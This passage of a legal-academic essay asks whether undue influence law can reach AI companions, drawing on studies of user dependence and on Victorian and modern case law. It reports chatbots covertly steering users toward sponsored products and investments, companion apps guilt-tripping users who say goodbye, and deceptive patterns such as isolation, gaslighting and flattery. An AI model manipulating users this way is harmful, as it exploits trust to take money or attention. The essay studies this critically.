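| Outcome | Longer daily use (participants chose this) | Engaging voice instead of text (researchers assigned this) |
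|---|---:|---:|
| Emotional dependence | +0.10 | −0.11 |
| Loneliness | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Socialising with people | −0.05 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Problematic use | +0.04 | −0.04 |

People who talked to ChatGPT for longer did worse on all four measures. But they decided how long to talk, and someone who was already becoming dependent would naturally talk for longer. The researchers did control the voice, and the more expressive version was associated with less dependence than text. That comparison is imperfect too, because the regression holds time constant even though the expressive voice itself led people to talk for longer (6.16 minutes a day, against 4.35 for text). The advantage of the voices also faded among people who used them most. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one at all makes people lonelier.

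Participants who trusted the chatbot more also ended up more dependent on it (β = 0.13). A claimant would want to prove this combination of trust and dependence. But the researchers measured trust only at the end, so the dependence may have come first.

In a parallel study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and collected 4,076 survey replies. They compared randomly chosen users of its voice mode with "power users", who had been among the thousand heaviest users on at least one day. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Only a minority of each group thought of ChatGPT as a friend, and power users were just slightly more likely to. Respondents chose to answer a pop-up survey, so they may not be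 typical.

### Isolation, and which comes first

Isolation matters to judges because an isolated person has nobody to question what the influencer proposes. Miss Allcard's sisterhood forbade her to consult outsiders without permission.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it most intensively at the start later used it more for companionship (β = 0.32) and told it more about themselves (β = 0.28), after adjusting for how much they did each at the start. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person (β = −0.17), and users who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

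This fits equally well with AI companions crowding out human company and with lonely people turning to AI, because the researchers measured time spent with other people and later AI use in the same survey. Almost two-thirds of the participants also dropped out of the study. Of those who stayed, about a quarter had stopped using Character.AI, so at least some users can break the attachment.

Experiments can separate cause from correlation, but the results so far are mixed. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. A month later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

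*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found stronger effects. The researchers adjusted a model internally to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. Signs of attachment depended on this setting, and some peaked at a moderate level. Distress at separation grew with repeated use. The setting affected whether people chose to say goodbye to the AI only in the repeated-use study, but people were not randomly assigned between that study and the single-use one, so this comparison is weaker. Still, this is the best evidence that an operator's design choices can produce attachment, and not just attract people prone to it. It doesn't show that attached people hand over their judgement.

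JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, finds little evidence that design features cause emotional harm across the whole population, though the correlations are accumulating. The lack of causal evidence is a serious problem for anyone who wants to regulate design, but less of a problem for an undue influence claim. In Dennis Pritler's case, it was enough that he depended on Susan Osborn when he made the gift. She had not made him old or lonely, and his estate did not have to prove that she had.

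The studies also don't show AI systems cutting users off from other people, as some human influencers do to get someone's property. In Fang and colleagues' trial, the text version of ChatGPT reminded users of the value of human connection in about 23% of its messages. Sharma and colleagues describe heavily dependent users who avoided other support even when Claude recommended it.

### Ascendancy

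Sharma and colleagues come closest to measuring ascendancy. They looked for "authority projection", in which a user puts the AI's judgement above their own. At the moderate level, a user might regularly tell the AI that it knows better. At the severe level, some users called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, including financial ones. Authority projection was notably rarer than vulnerability, which reached a severe level in about one conversation in 300. Some of it was role-play, and in some flagged conversations the user was playing the master. Most commonly, users treated the AI as an expert or mentor.

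Authority projection and attachment were most strongly associated with signs that a risk had turned into harm. For example, some users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written, then regretted it. The researchers found signs of such distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600. The true figure is probably higher, because people who regret a decision don't always tell the chatbot.

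Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Pritler, too, was by all accounts pleased with Osborn. An operator therefore couldn't defend a suspicious payment just by showing that the user was pleased with the agent.

### Older users

These studies provide the least evidence about older people, whom undue influence law has most often protected. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that roughly three-quarters of those aged 65 and over never use chatbots. In the Gallup poll, only 7% of baby boomers who sought financial advice asked AI, while 55% went to a professional. The poll also found that 15% of boomers had at least some confidence in AI for financial guidance, compared with 36% of millennials.

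So older people as a group are less exposed for now, but the minority who use AI may not be. In Fang and colleagues' trial, older participants were more likely to end up emotionally dependent on the chatbot. This was an exploratory result, and the average participant was 40, so it would be a mistake to apply it to an 85-year-old widower.

Huntington notes in *AI Companions and Family Law* that New York's Office for the Aging gives AI companions to older residents for free, so some users did not seek one out. The programme began as a pilot with 900 devices and now has its own line in the state budget. Users report good experiences, and depending on a companion may be worthwhile for someone who would otherwise have nobody.

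### Memory, availability and overnight changes

Unlike Osborn, who had to go home at night, an AI companion is available at any hour and is never short-tempered. It can also remember small details from months of conversation that a friend would have forgotten. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, point out that these useful features are not humanlike, so rules that only stop chatbots from seeming human would not cover them.

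Relationships between people end naturally when someone moves away, loses interest or dies. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests that without such an ending, users can become trapped in relationships with AI companions. It quotes a user of the companion app Replika who knew the AI was a program but still cared about it and worried about how it would cope if they could no longer talk. This is a single post, and the paper's causal claims are hypotheses, but someone with that fear has a reason to keep an account open.

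A third party, the company that runs the companion, can change its personality overnight. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) gives three examples. In February 2023, Replika's operator removed sexual role-play, and users found companions they had known for months or years "cold" and "distant". Character.AI tightened its filters during 2023 and 2024, and familiar characters became evasive. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT much more flattering, and the company reversed it within days.

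Lange argues from these cases that the operator, not the AI, holds the power over the user. Friendship and similar relationships presuppose that what each person contributes is their own, that no outsider controls either person's behavior, and that no outsider can replace one of them while the relationship continues. AI companions fail all three conditions. If a friend turns cold, you can ask why, and the friend is accountable for the change. A Replika user could ask only the companion, which had not made the decision. Lange concludes that, other things being equal, it is wrong for a company to design a product that invites the trust of a personal relationship while keeping this power.

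In *The Law of Attachment*, Huntington, a family-law scholar at Columbia, says that the chatbot only feels like the other party, and that the user's real relationship is with the company behind it. Huntington argues that family law already deals with people whose attachment to someone makes them vulnerable, but does not want the law to treat chatbots as spouses. Family law supports good relationships, steps in when one is abusive, and sometimes shifts power towards the weaker party. It also requires people who offer therapy to be trained and licensed, a rule that has not been applied to AI companions sold for that purpose.

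This account explains why a user's attachment should be taken seriously. Family law supports the user less clearly when money is involved. English judges cite affection as the reason for not presuming undue influence between spouses, and an operator might cite it to defend a gift from a devoted user. One could reply that a wife feels affection for the husband who receives her gift, whereas the user feels affection for the companion and the company gets the money.

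Lange's argument is also limited because an operator can control the AI without controlling the user. The people who felt betrayed by the Replika update could plainly still object, and an operator that keeps changing a companion's personality may weaken its influence over them. A claimant would still need to show that the operator's control had some bearing on the payment.

### Vulnerability that develops during use

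Many legal protections depend on knowing in advance who is vulnerable. Privacy law gives children special treatment, for example, and FINRA's Rule 2165 covers customers who are 65 or older, or impaired. Teo and colleagues argue that this approach works poorly for AI companions, because a healthy adult may become vulnerable through months of conversation. Zhang and colleagues found that intensive users later confided more in their chatbots, which is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it.

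Undue influence handles this problem better than most laws do. Pritler did not belong to a protected category when he met Osborn, and the Court of Appeal looked at their relationship as it stood when he gave her the money. Teo and colleagues also worry that a harmful conversation is hard to trace to the company's intentions, because the model's output is hard to predict. English judges don't require bad intentions for undue influence, but they have yet to decide whether software can exert it.

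### Most use is brief and practical

This evidence could give a misleading picture of the ordinary user. About half of the adults in Gottfried and colleagues' survey did not use chatbots. Around four in ten used them to look for information, and 38% of those with jobs used them at work. One in ten used them for emotional support, and Pew Research Center, which ran the survey, reports that 4% used them for companionship. Phang and colleagues found that most of the users they sampled talked to ChatGPT in neutral or task-oriented ways. About 40% of the Claude conversations in Anthropic's sample were about software development. Fang and colleagues' participants agreed to talk for at least five minutes a day and averaged 5.32 minutes.

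On these figures, an English court would have no good reason to add AI agent and user to the short list of relationships, such as doctor and patient, in which it presumes influence. The typical user is much more like an ordinary bank customer than a patient.

But a bank customer can still try to prove that the banker came to dominate them, and a small share of users may be able to prove something similar about an AI agent. Even a small share can be a large number when a chatbot is widely used. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 of them with severely vulnerable people.

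People who use an AI for practical tasks can also come to depend on it emotionally. Among the heaviest users in Fang and colleagues' trial, those who discussed non-personal topics showed more emotional dependence than those who chose their own topics. JCOTS found no distinction useful for policy between products sold as AI companions and general chatbots that people use for company. The Massachusetts woman who exchanged declarations of love with Claude had started by asking an AI about her dogs' food.

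## Can AI systems turn a user's trust into money?

Undue influence requires a transaction as well as a relationship. However much a user trusts an AI agent, a court has nothing to set aside until the user pays, gives or signs something. Several large experiments show that AI systems can change what people buy, how they invest and how much they give. There is much less evidence that a long or close relationship adds to this effect, even though the doctrine depends on the relationship.

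### How closeness earns money

Companion apps are still a fairly small business. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen, cites estimates from the app-data firm Appfigures that at least 337 of these apps were earning money worldwide in 2025, and that together they would take in more than $120 million that year. That is an average of about $360,000 per app, though a few popular apps probably earn most of it. The estimate leaves out what people pay for general chatbots that they use for company.

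AI companion apps charge for subscriptions, sell extras or show advertisements. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked at six of them and found that three carried advertisements and five sold premium add-ons. An operator gains when a user finds it hard to leave, because it earns more from advertisements the longer the user stays and more from subscriptions if the user doesn't cancel.

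Claypool also draws on a business-school case study of how Replika's operator tried to make money. The company's own research had found that its heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as trauma, terminal illness, divorce or job loss. Heavy users are not necessarily heavy spenders. But under California's definition of undue influence, it matters whether the influencer knew that the victim was vulnerable, and an operator with research like this would find it hard to deny knowing, in general terms, that its heavy users tended to be vulnerable.

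Salvi and colleagues note that major companies that make general assistants have recently started trying advertising in chats, after earlier calling it a "last resort". They also cite an estimate that 23% of American consumers made a purchase with AI's help in December 2025. OpenAI earns money from advertising in ChatGPT but, for now, not from purchases through its Wallet.

Charities have reason to want persuasive software because an AI system can write to every donor individually at almost no cost. People still do most fundraising, according to *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026).

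### Paying to continue the conversation

BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, tested three services with DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic at the French university SciencesPo. The testers invented one user for each service and held conversations of about half an hour over six weeks in December 2025 and January 2026. "Mark", who wanted a girlfriend, used Replika. "Maya", who wanted advice about her mental health and a violent relationship, talked to a "therapist" character on Character.AI. "Anna", a minor, used My AI, the chatbot built into Snapchat.

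Replika came closest to charging for affection. Mark could have the character as a friend for free, but had to pay to make it his girlfriend or wife. The character began to flirt with him in friend mode anyway, and made up dates and hotel stays. Selfies, voice messages, sexual content and "secret messages" all required a subscription, and the app pressed him harder to subscribe when the conversation was most emotional or sexual. The character seemed to have no information about these prompts, although the same company runs both.

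The other two services were more restrained about money. Character.AI emailed Maya to bring her back, although she had told it about violence at home. My AI mentioned Snapchat's paid service mainly when Anna tried to use a feature that required it, such as making images. It also avoided giving her professional financial advice.

Each invented user tried only one service, so some of the differences between services may come from the users. For example, a chatbot ought to be more careful with a child than with a grown man. The testers also recorded when Replika asks for money but didn't measure payments, so their results don't show whether asking at that moment gets users to pay.

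Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, offer a general name for such techniques. A relationship-based deceptive pattern is an interface design that exploits people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that they serve the product's interests instead of their own. The researchers had interviews and diaries from people with AI partners, the full ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and their own test conversations with Character.AI characters. They describe seven patterns:

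- baiting the user into an argument, which uses up free messages;
- isolating the user from other people, so that the chatbot seems a necessary source of support;
- manufacturing intimacy, for example by treating an ordinary remark as a brave confession;
- coaxing the user to keep talking with one follow-up question after another;
- soliciting care for the chatbot, which could help to sell virtual clothes and gifts;
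- praising and agreeing with the user too much;
- gaslighting, or making the user doubt their own judgement.

Some of the links to revenue are guesses about what a company could charge for, but two of the users mentioned money themselves. One said that arguing with the chatbot quickly used up the free limit, "and then you have to pay". Another complained to ChatGPT that it was seducing them into considering a new subscription.

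The first remark is a fairly clear account of paying because of a relationship, since the user wanted to make up after a quarrel. It doesn't show that the operator planned the quarrel. A model trained on a lot of romantic fiction might start arguments even if nobody had thought about the message limit. But there could still be undue influence without a plan, because undue influence doesn't require bad intentions.

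In a larger case, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's GPT-4o model in August 2025, and users who had become attached to it protested. Claypool reported in January 2026 that OpenAI had restored access for users who paid. Anyone who subscribed just to get the old model back was paying directly for a relationship. Claypool doesn't say how many people did this. Keeping an old model running costs money, so the charge alone doesn't prove that OpenAI set out to profit from users' attachment.

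In lawsuits, families in the United States allege that Character.AI's design made their children dependent on it and cut them off from other people. According to the clinic's summary, the allegations concern suicide, sexual content and isolation, not payments.

### What happens when a user says goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues studied how companion apps respond when someone tries to leave. On each of six apps, they had the model GPT-4o play a user, exchange four pairs of messages with a character and then send a prepared goodbye. They did this 200 times per app. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies tried to hold the user back, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes itself as a "wellness buddy", never did. (The paper's abstract gives 43% and calls these real farewells. The apps were real, but the people saying goodbye were not.)

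The researchers then tested the same kinds of reply on people in preregistered experiments, meaning that they had published their analysis plans in advance. In one, 1,161 participants talked to a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion answered with a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people only read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

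| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100, second experiment) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
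| Begs the user to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer than the plain farewell. The hint worked best and was the safest for the operator, since it did not make people significantly more likely to want to quit. Statistical tests linked the extra engagement to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that about three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they wanted to go. Many did so politely, even when the companion had just written that it was grabbing their arm.

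De Freitas and colleagues measured engagement in seconds, messages and words, and nobody in their experiments could buy anything. An operator that shows advertisements might earn a little from another minute and a half, and one that sells subscriptions might keep a customer for another month, but both are inferences from the business model. Staying to find out what the "one more thing" is also isn't an act that a court could undo.

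### Models that favour a sponsor

Other researchers have measured purchases, or something close to them. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues separates the effect of talking to an AI system from the effect of telling it to sell. About 20% of participants would have picked a sponsored book by chance. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books first, 22.4% picked one. With a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not a significant increase. The figure rose to 61.2% only when the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade.

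Fewer than a quarter of the people in the persuasion group reported noticing any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its aim, it became less persuasive, at 40.7%, but only 14.6% of people noticed any bias.

The chatbots praised sponsored books warmly, but the tactics most closely associated with success were raising doubts about the other books and describing them without enthusiasm. The chatbots rarely made things up, so a rule against false statements would have caught very little of this.

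It is less clear that the participants lost anything. They could exchange their chosen book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. After the researchers explained the trick, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. Several other experiments have also found that models favor sponsors, but *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that this preference doesn't measure how much worse off users are. For example, a reader who wanted a thriller and got a different one may not be worse off.

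Users can also protect themselves quite easily. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated an earlier study of sponsored recommendations on twelve models and found that a short request from the user, about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words), removed the sponsor's advantage on every model. The paper treats harmful sponsored products as an exception that educating users will not solve. The defence also works only if the user is suspicious enough to type the request. This matters for undue influence because someone who trusts the agent has no reason to type it.

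The way an assistant phrases its advice may encourage that trust. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,536 answers to shopping questions from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI summaries in Google Search. When ChatGPT recommended products, it stated a preference in the first person 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for the search summaries. This phrasing sounds like advice from a friend who has tried the product, but the recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated the question. The audit does not show that advertisers influenced the answers.

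### Investments and donations

In OpenAI's MakeMePay evaluation, one model tried to persuade another to hand over money. This was a reasonable early check, but the model that paid had no savings to lose and no attachment to the model that asked. Experiments with people have since provided better evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests without people are not enough, because manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind.

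A Google DeepMind study tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In the financial part, 3,309 people divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a riskier one. Some then talked to a chatbot secretly instructed to favour one of the funds, while others read cards that also favoured one. Among people who had initially preferred the other fund, 62% to 65% switched after talking to the chatbot, compared with 35% after reading the cards.

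Participants in the British and American versions could then keep a bonus of £1 or $1, or stake it on their final investment plan, which might double or halve it. Separate groups discussed a public policy or a food supplement and had similar choices about money. The table shows the share of participants who committed some of their bonus, calculated from the study's counts.

| Decision | Read one-sided cards | Chatbot told to favour one side | Chatbot also told to use manipulative tactics |
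|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stake the bonus on their investment plan | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Donate to a group campaigning on the policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Give up some of the bonus to try the supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Only the differences for investments were statistically significant, and some of the chatbot's success there may have been honest. The researchers suggest that a conversation helped people engage with the technical details better than cards did, and someone who understands a plan is more willing to back it. But participants in the financial part also tended to trust the chatbot, which had a hidden aim throughout. After a single conversation, they tended to agree that its main priority was to help them decide well, giving this an average of 3.8 out of 5.

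Telling the chatbot to manipulate people did not make them significantly more likely to commit money in any of the three parts. The instruction did change what the chatbot wrote. In the policy conversations, where the researchers counted manipulative tactics, the share of replies containing one rose from 8.8% to 30.3%. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less success. This is a problem for any legal test that looks mainly for sinister tactics, because the chatbot without the instruction was about as effective.

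The strongest result on donations comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026). *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who were paid £140 an hour, in written conversations about Save the Children. AI was more than three times as effective at raising real donations. The canvassers may have been less persuasive in writing than in speech, but the gap is very large.

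This fits with the weak effect on donations in the DeepMind study, where the chatbot argued about a policy and an invented campaign group then asked for money. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, tested fundraising itself.

In their other experiments, on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues also looked into why AI won. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. If the same is true of fundraising, the donors gave because a stranger made a good case, which the law of undue influence allows.

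Smaller studies add little about trust. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 people, Caffier and colleagues showed participants short charity appeals written like social media posts and let them donate a ten-cent bonus. Posts written by an AI model raised slightly more than posts written by people. Matching the post to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion helped in the second experiment, but this is much cruder than personalisation based on a year of private conversation. An older study, *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024), looked at whether a more human-like chatbot makes people more willing to donate. In that study, 81.6% of participants were willing to give the full $10, which left little room for any design to increase donations.

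### Does a closer relationship raise payments?

Dennis Pritler probably would not have given his savings to a stranger who asked for them. The doctrine assumes that the relationship made the difference, which is plausible in his case. To show the same for an AI agent, researchers would have to compare how people respond to the same financial suggestion from an agent they have known for months and from a new one. None of the experiments above made this comparison. They show that AI can persuade people, but in most of them the participants had first encountered the AI system only a few minutes earlier.

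In the nearest test, a third preregistered experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,160 people talked to the companion for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The companion then replied with either a plain farewell or the hint about one more thing. The hint kept people talking just as well after 5 minutes as after 15. This is weak evidence against the doctrine's assumption, because 15 minutes is too short to form much of a relationship and the experiment again measured time rather than money. The hint also works through curiosity, which doesn't require affection. The researchers accept that guilt or a sense of obligation might work better after a much longer or more intimate acquaintance.

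Other researchers point out the same gap. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings that still need testing. Salvi and colleagues studied a single shopping session, and think that repeated contact could either build trust or make people more sceptical. Both seem possible. For example, a user whose agent has recommended several bad products may pay less attention to its later recommendations.

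The experiments could also mean that operators don't need a relationship with users, since an unfamiliar chatbot can nearly triple how often people choose sponsored books in one session. Operators would then have less reason to spend a year winning someone's affection, and their influence would look more like very good salesmanship than like Susan Osborn's. But the stakes in these experiments were tiny. People may let a stranger choose their e-book and still refuse to let one decide what happens to their savings, so the relationship could matter most for the large transfers that courts care about. Testing this by persuading lonely people to give up their savings would be unethical.

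Operators probably hold the best data, since they can match a user's conversations with what the user spent. But a simple correlation between closeness and spending would be hard to interpret. Replika charges for romantic modes, so spending can increase closeness as well as result from it. Attached users also stay longer, so they have more months to pay.

A better study would randomly vary how warmly an agent behaves over several weeks, then make every user the same modest offer with the same arguments for it. Researchers have already varied how strongly a model seeks a relationship and measured the resulting attachment, and adding a purchase at the end would not be difficult. If users of the warmer version bought more, that would be good evidence that the relationship itself caused the extra sales.

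An individual claimant would not have to wait for a study of how trust affects payments on average. A judge decides whether one person's trust led to one payment, and can use the messages between that person and the AI. The average effect matters more to a legislature or court considering whether to presume undue influence whenever a user makes a large payment at an AI companion's suggestion.

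## Can influence be undue when the influencer is not a person?

Even if researchers proved that trust in an AI agent leads users to pay more, a judge would still need someone to hold responsible. An AI system is not a legal person. Unlike Susan Osborn, it cannot own money, so a court cannot order it to give any back, and it cannot testify about a gift.

In an invented example, a retired man has talked to an AI companion every evening for a year. One night the companion writes that the company running it may have to close, and that a gift would help. He sends the company £60,000. Nobody at the company wrote that message or had heard of him before the money arrived. The companion influenced him, but only the company gained from the gift.

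In the *Journal of Equity*, Paterson and Bant explore whether and how the doctrine can respond to dealings between consumers and AI services, according to the University of Melbourne's *The Ethics of Interacting with Machines*. They point out that AI is not sentient, and that these services pursue purposes that humans have defined. The company could argue that a program without feelings or understanding cannot abuse anyone's trust. The retired man's lawyer could answer that people chose the program's purposes, so the court should look at those people.

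### The spirit in *Lyon v Home*

A Victorian court dealt with a similar puzzle in *Lyon v Home* (1868). Mrs Lyon, a widow, had consulted the spirit medium Daniel Dunglas Home. The Spectator described how her dead husband supposedly told her to treat Home as a son and settle £700 a year on him. She gave him far more, then sued. In May 1868, The Spectator reported, Vice-Chancellor Giffard ordered Home to transfer back £60,000 worth of stock.

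Mrs Lyon won her case even though she did not seem easy to fool. Home's barrister brought out her shrewdness so well in cross-examination that The Spectator thought her "by no means a helpless woman".

Like the AI companion, the spirit appeared to be the adviser but could neither own property nor give evidence. This did not help Home, because the messages had come through him and he had the stock. A judge could reason the same way about the retired man, because the message to him came through a system the company runs and his money went to the company.

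The analogy fails in other respects. Home knew Mrs Lyon personally and presumably knew where the messages came from. A barrister in *Morley v Loughnan* (1893) summarised her case as one of a confidential relationship that Home had obtained by fraud. The company in the example, by contrast, has not pretended that anyone else is speaking. The retired man knows that the companion is a program, and the message about closing may even be true. A sceptic about spirits would say that Home made up every word, whereas nobody at an AI company chooses the individual sentences that its model generates.

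A medium who believed in the messages would be a better comparison. *The Equitable Doctrine of Undue Influence* (Ridge, 2003) describes a similar Australian case, *Quek v Beggs* (1990). Mrs Quek, who was dying and had cut herself off from her children, gave most of what she owned to her Baptist pastor, Mr Beggs, because she believed God had asked her to. On a generous reading of the facts, Beggs believed it too. The judge still set the gifts aside because Beggs had not rebutted the presumption of undue influence.

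If the pastor could not keep what Mrs Quek gave him despite his sincerity, a company could hardly keep a very large gift merely because its engineers had not written the request for it. But Beggs had befriended Mrs Quek himself, whereas the company's only relationship with the retired man is through software. The man's lawyer would have to persuade a court that this is enough.

### Treating the AI's words as the operator's

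The simplest way to connect the AI to its operator is attribution, which treats what the AI wrote as if the operator had written it. Organisations always act through someone or something else, and courts have already set aside gifts to organisations because of what their representatives did or failed to do.

Ridge discusses the example of *Hartigan v International Society for Krishna Consciousness* (2002). Mrs Hartigan, who was 36 and pregnant with her third child, gave the Hare Krishna society her farm in New South Wales, her only substantial asset. From her own understanding of the scriptures, she thought that giving up possessions would help her spiritual growth. The judge found that nobody in the movement had tried to deceive or pressure her, but the society still lost the farm. During the negotiations she had come to trust two local representatives. He held that they should have arranged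 independent advice for her, and should have noticed and corrected her mistake about the teaching, which did not expect a mother of young children to give away her property.

A user can misunderstand an AI companion in a similar way, for example by believing that it will suffer if the account closes. Such a belief may appear in the chat many times before the user pays. If two human representatives had read those messages and said nothing, *Hartigan* would count against their employer. With an AI agent, probably no human read them. A judge would have to decide whether an operator can avoid the duty to correct a user's mistake by leaving the conversation to software. That would be a strange result, because an operator could then lower its legal risk by employing fewer people.

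*Hartigan* may also be a problem for claimants, because the judge based his decision on Mrs Hartigan's trust in two people and did not treat a text as the influencer, even though the scriptures had more effect on her than either representative did. An AI agent is somewhere between a text and a representative. It is not a person, but unlike a book it answers the user's doubts and changes its argument when the user hesitates.

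*Contract Law and Persuasive Design* (Tjong Tjin Tai, 2023) describes the same ambiguity more generally. It places AI between a mere technical means and an auxiliary, someone to whom a task is delegated and whom lawyers presume to be human. If the companion is a technical means, the company itself asked the retired man for money, just as it might have by letter. If the companion is more like a salesman, the court must consider when an employer is responsible for what its staff do.

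Employers have their strongest excuse for an employee's misconduct when the employee acted for private reasons. An Australian court considered this situation in *Illuzzi v Christian Outreach Centre* (1997), where a church's "salvation counsellor" had persuaded a member of his Bible study group to guarantee the counsellor's bank loan. The claimant wanted to hold the church responsible. An AI companion has no bank loan or private life, so its operator can't blame its conduct on personal greed.

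The operator can still argue that it did not foresee the message. That is a reasonable argument against punishing the operator, but a much weaker one for letting it keep the £60,000, since setting the gift aside would only return it to where it was before.

### The operator as the influencer

A lawyer could also argue, without relying on the individual messages, that the company influenced the man through the product's design. The High Court of Australia (1936) held in *Johnson v Buttress* that the presumption arises when the recipient can exercise dominion over the giver because of the giver's trust and confidence. A company that chooses a companion's personality, decides what it remembers and can change both overnight is arguably in that position.

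This approach suits products in which no single message accounts for the influence. In BEUC's test of Replika, requests to subscribe came at intimate moments, and the character's messages did not seem to take them into account. A judge might find nothing objectionable in those messages alone, but would see from the whole product that the company had arranged for affection and requests for payment to arrive together.

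The retired man trusts the companion but may not trust the company at all, which the company could raise as a defence. Home could not have done so, because Mrs Lyon trusted him as well as the spirit.

Marks argues that an AI system can create a legal duty by itself, through what it says, how it presents itself and the trust it cultivates, and that the company that placed the system before a vulnerable user is responsible for this duty. His argument concerns fiduciary duties, but it could be extended to undue influence. It seems unfair to let a company build a product to win people's trust and then claim that they trusted only the product, not the company.

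A design also affects every user, and most users will never make a large gift, so in practice a claim about design would probably rely on particular messages too.

Sometimes one company trains the model and another builds the companion from it. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, would hold each responsible for what it controls, whether that is setting the training goals or monitoring and revising the product. This works well for duties about conduct but matters less for undue influence, where the main question is who has the money. If the retired man's £60,000 went to the company that built the companion, the company that trained the model has no gift to return.

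### When someone else gets the money

Suppose instead that the companion talks the retired man into giving £60,000 to an animal charity. The operator has no connection with the charity, and the charity knows nothing about the conversations.

Since *Bridgeman v Green* (1757), English law has been strict with people who innocently receive gifts obtained through someone else's undue influence. Henry Bridgeman had given money to his servant, George Green, and to Green's wife and brother. Wilmot, one of the judges, accepted that there was no evidence that the wife or brother had influenced Bridgeman. He still held that they could not keep the money, however "chaste" the hand that received it, because it had come to them through Green's undue influence.

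*Morley v Loughnan* applied this rule on a larger scale. Henry Morley, a rich man with epilepsy, had a paid travelling companion, William Loughnan, who converted him to a strict Protestant sect and took him into his own household. Over about seven years Loughnan obtained some £140,000. He controlled Morley's diet and medicine, drafted several of his letters and ended his attachment to a young woman. When Morley's executors looked for records of the payments, they found cheque books with the counterfoils torn out. Loughnan had passed £10,000 to each of his two brothers. The judge also ruled against the brothers, and quoted Wilmot to explain why.

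Someone who gives something of value in return for what they receive is in a better position. The bank in *Waller-Edwards* had lent money, so it lost its mortgage only because it knew enough to be put on inquiry. On these principles, a shop that sells the retired man a new boiler can keep the price even if the companion's influence was undue, unless the shop knew or should have suspected this. An advertiser who pays to have its products recommended to emotionally attached users would find it harder to claim that it didn't know about the influence. The animal charity gave nothing in return, so under *Bridgeman* its ignorance would not help it.

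A recipient's knowledge of the undue influence can still matter when the recipient is close to the influencer. Estates Gazette reports an English case in which the claimants sued a husband for the benefits he had received as co-owner of a house, saying he had known of his wife's undue influence. The court allowed the claims.

It also doesn't seem to matter that the AI companion wasn't seeking a benefit for itself. In *Naidoo and Another v Naidu and Others* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that undue influence is not limited to people who seek a benefit for themselves. The transaction is wrong because a trusted person abused that trust.

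But Wilmot was talking about the influence of "the person procuring the gift", and *Naidoo* also assumes that somebody abused their position. Nobody procured the gift to the animal charity. The operator neither wanted it nor profited from it. When the company receives the money, a judge can look past the software to the company. Here the judge would have to decide whether the software's own influence can be undue.

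### Does anyone have to do something wrong?

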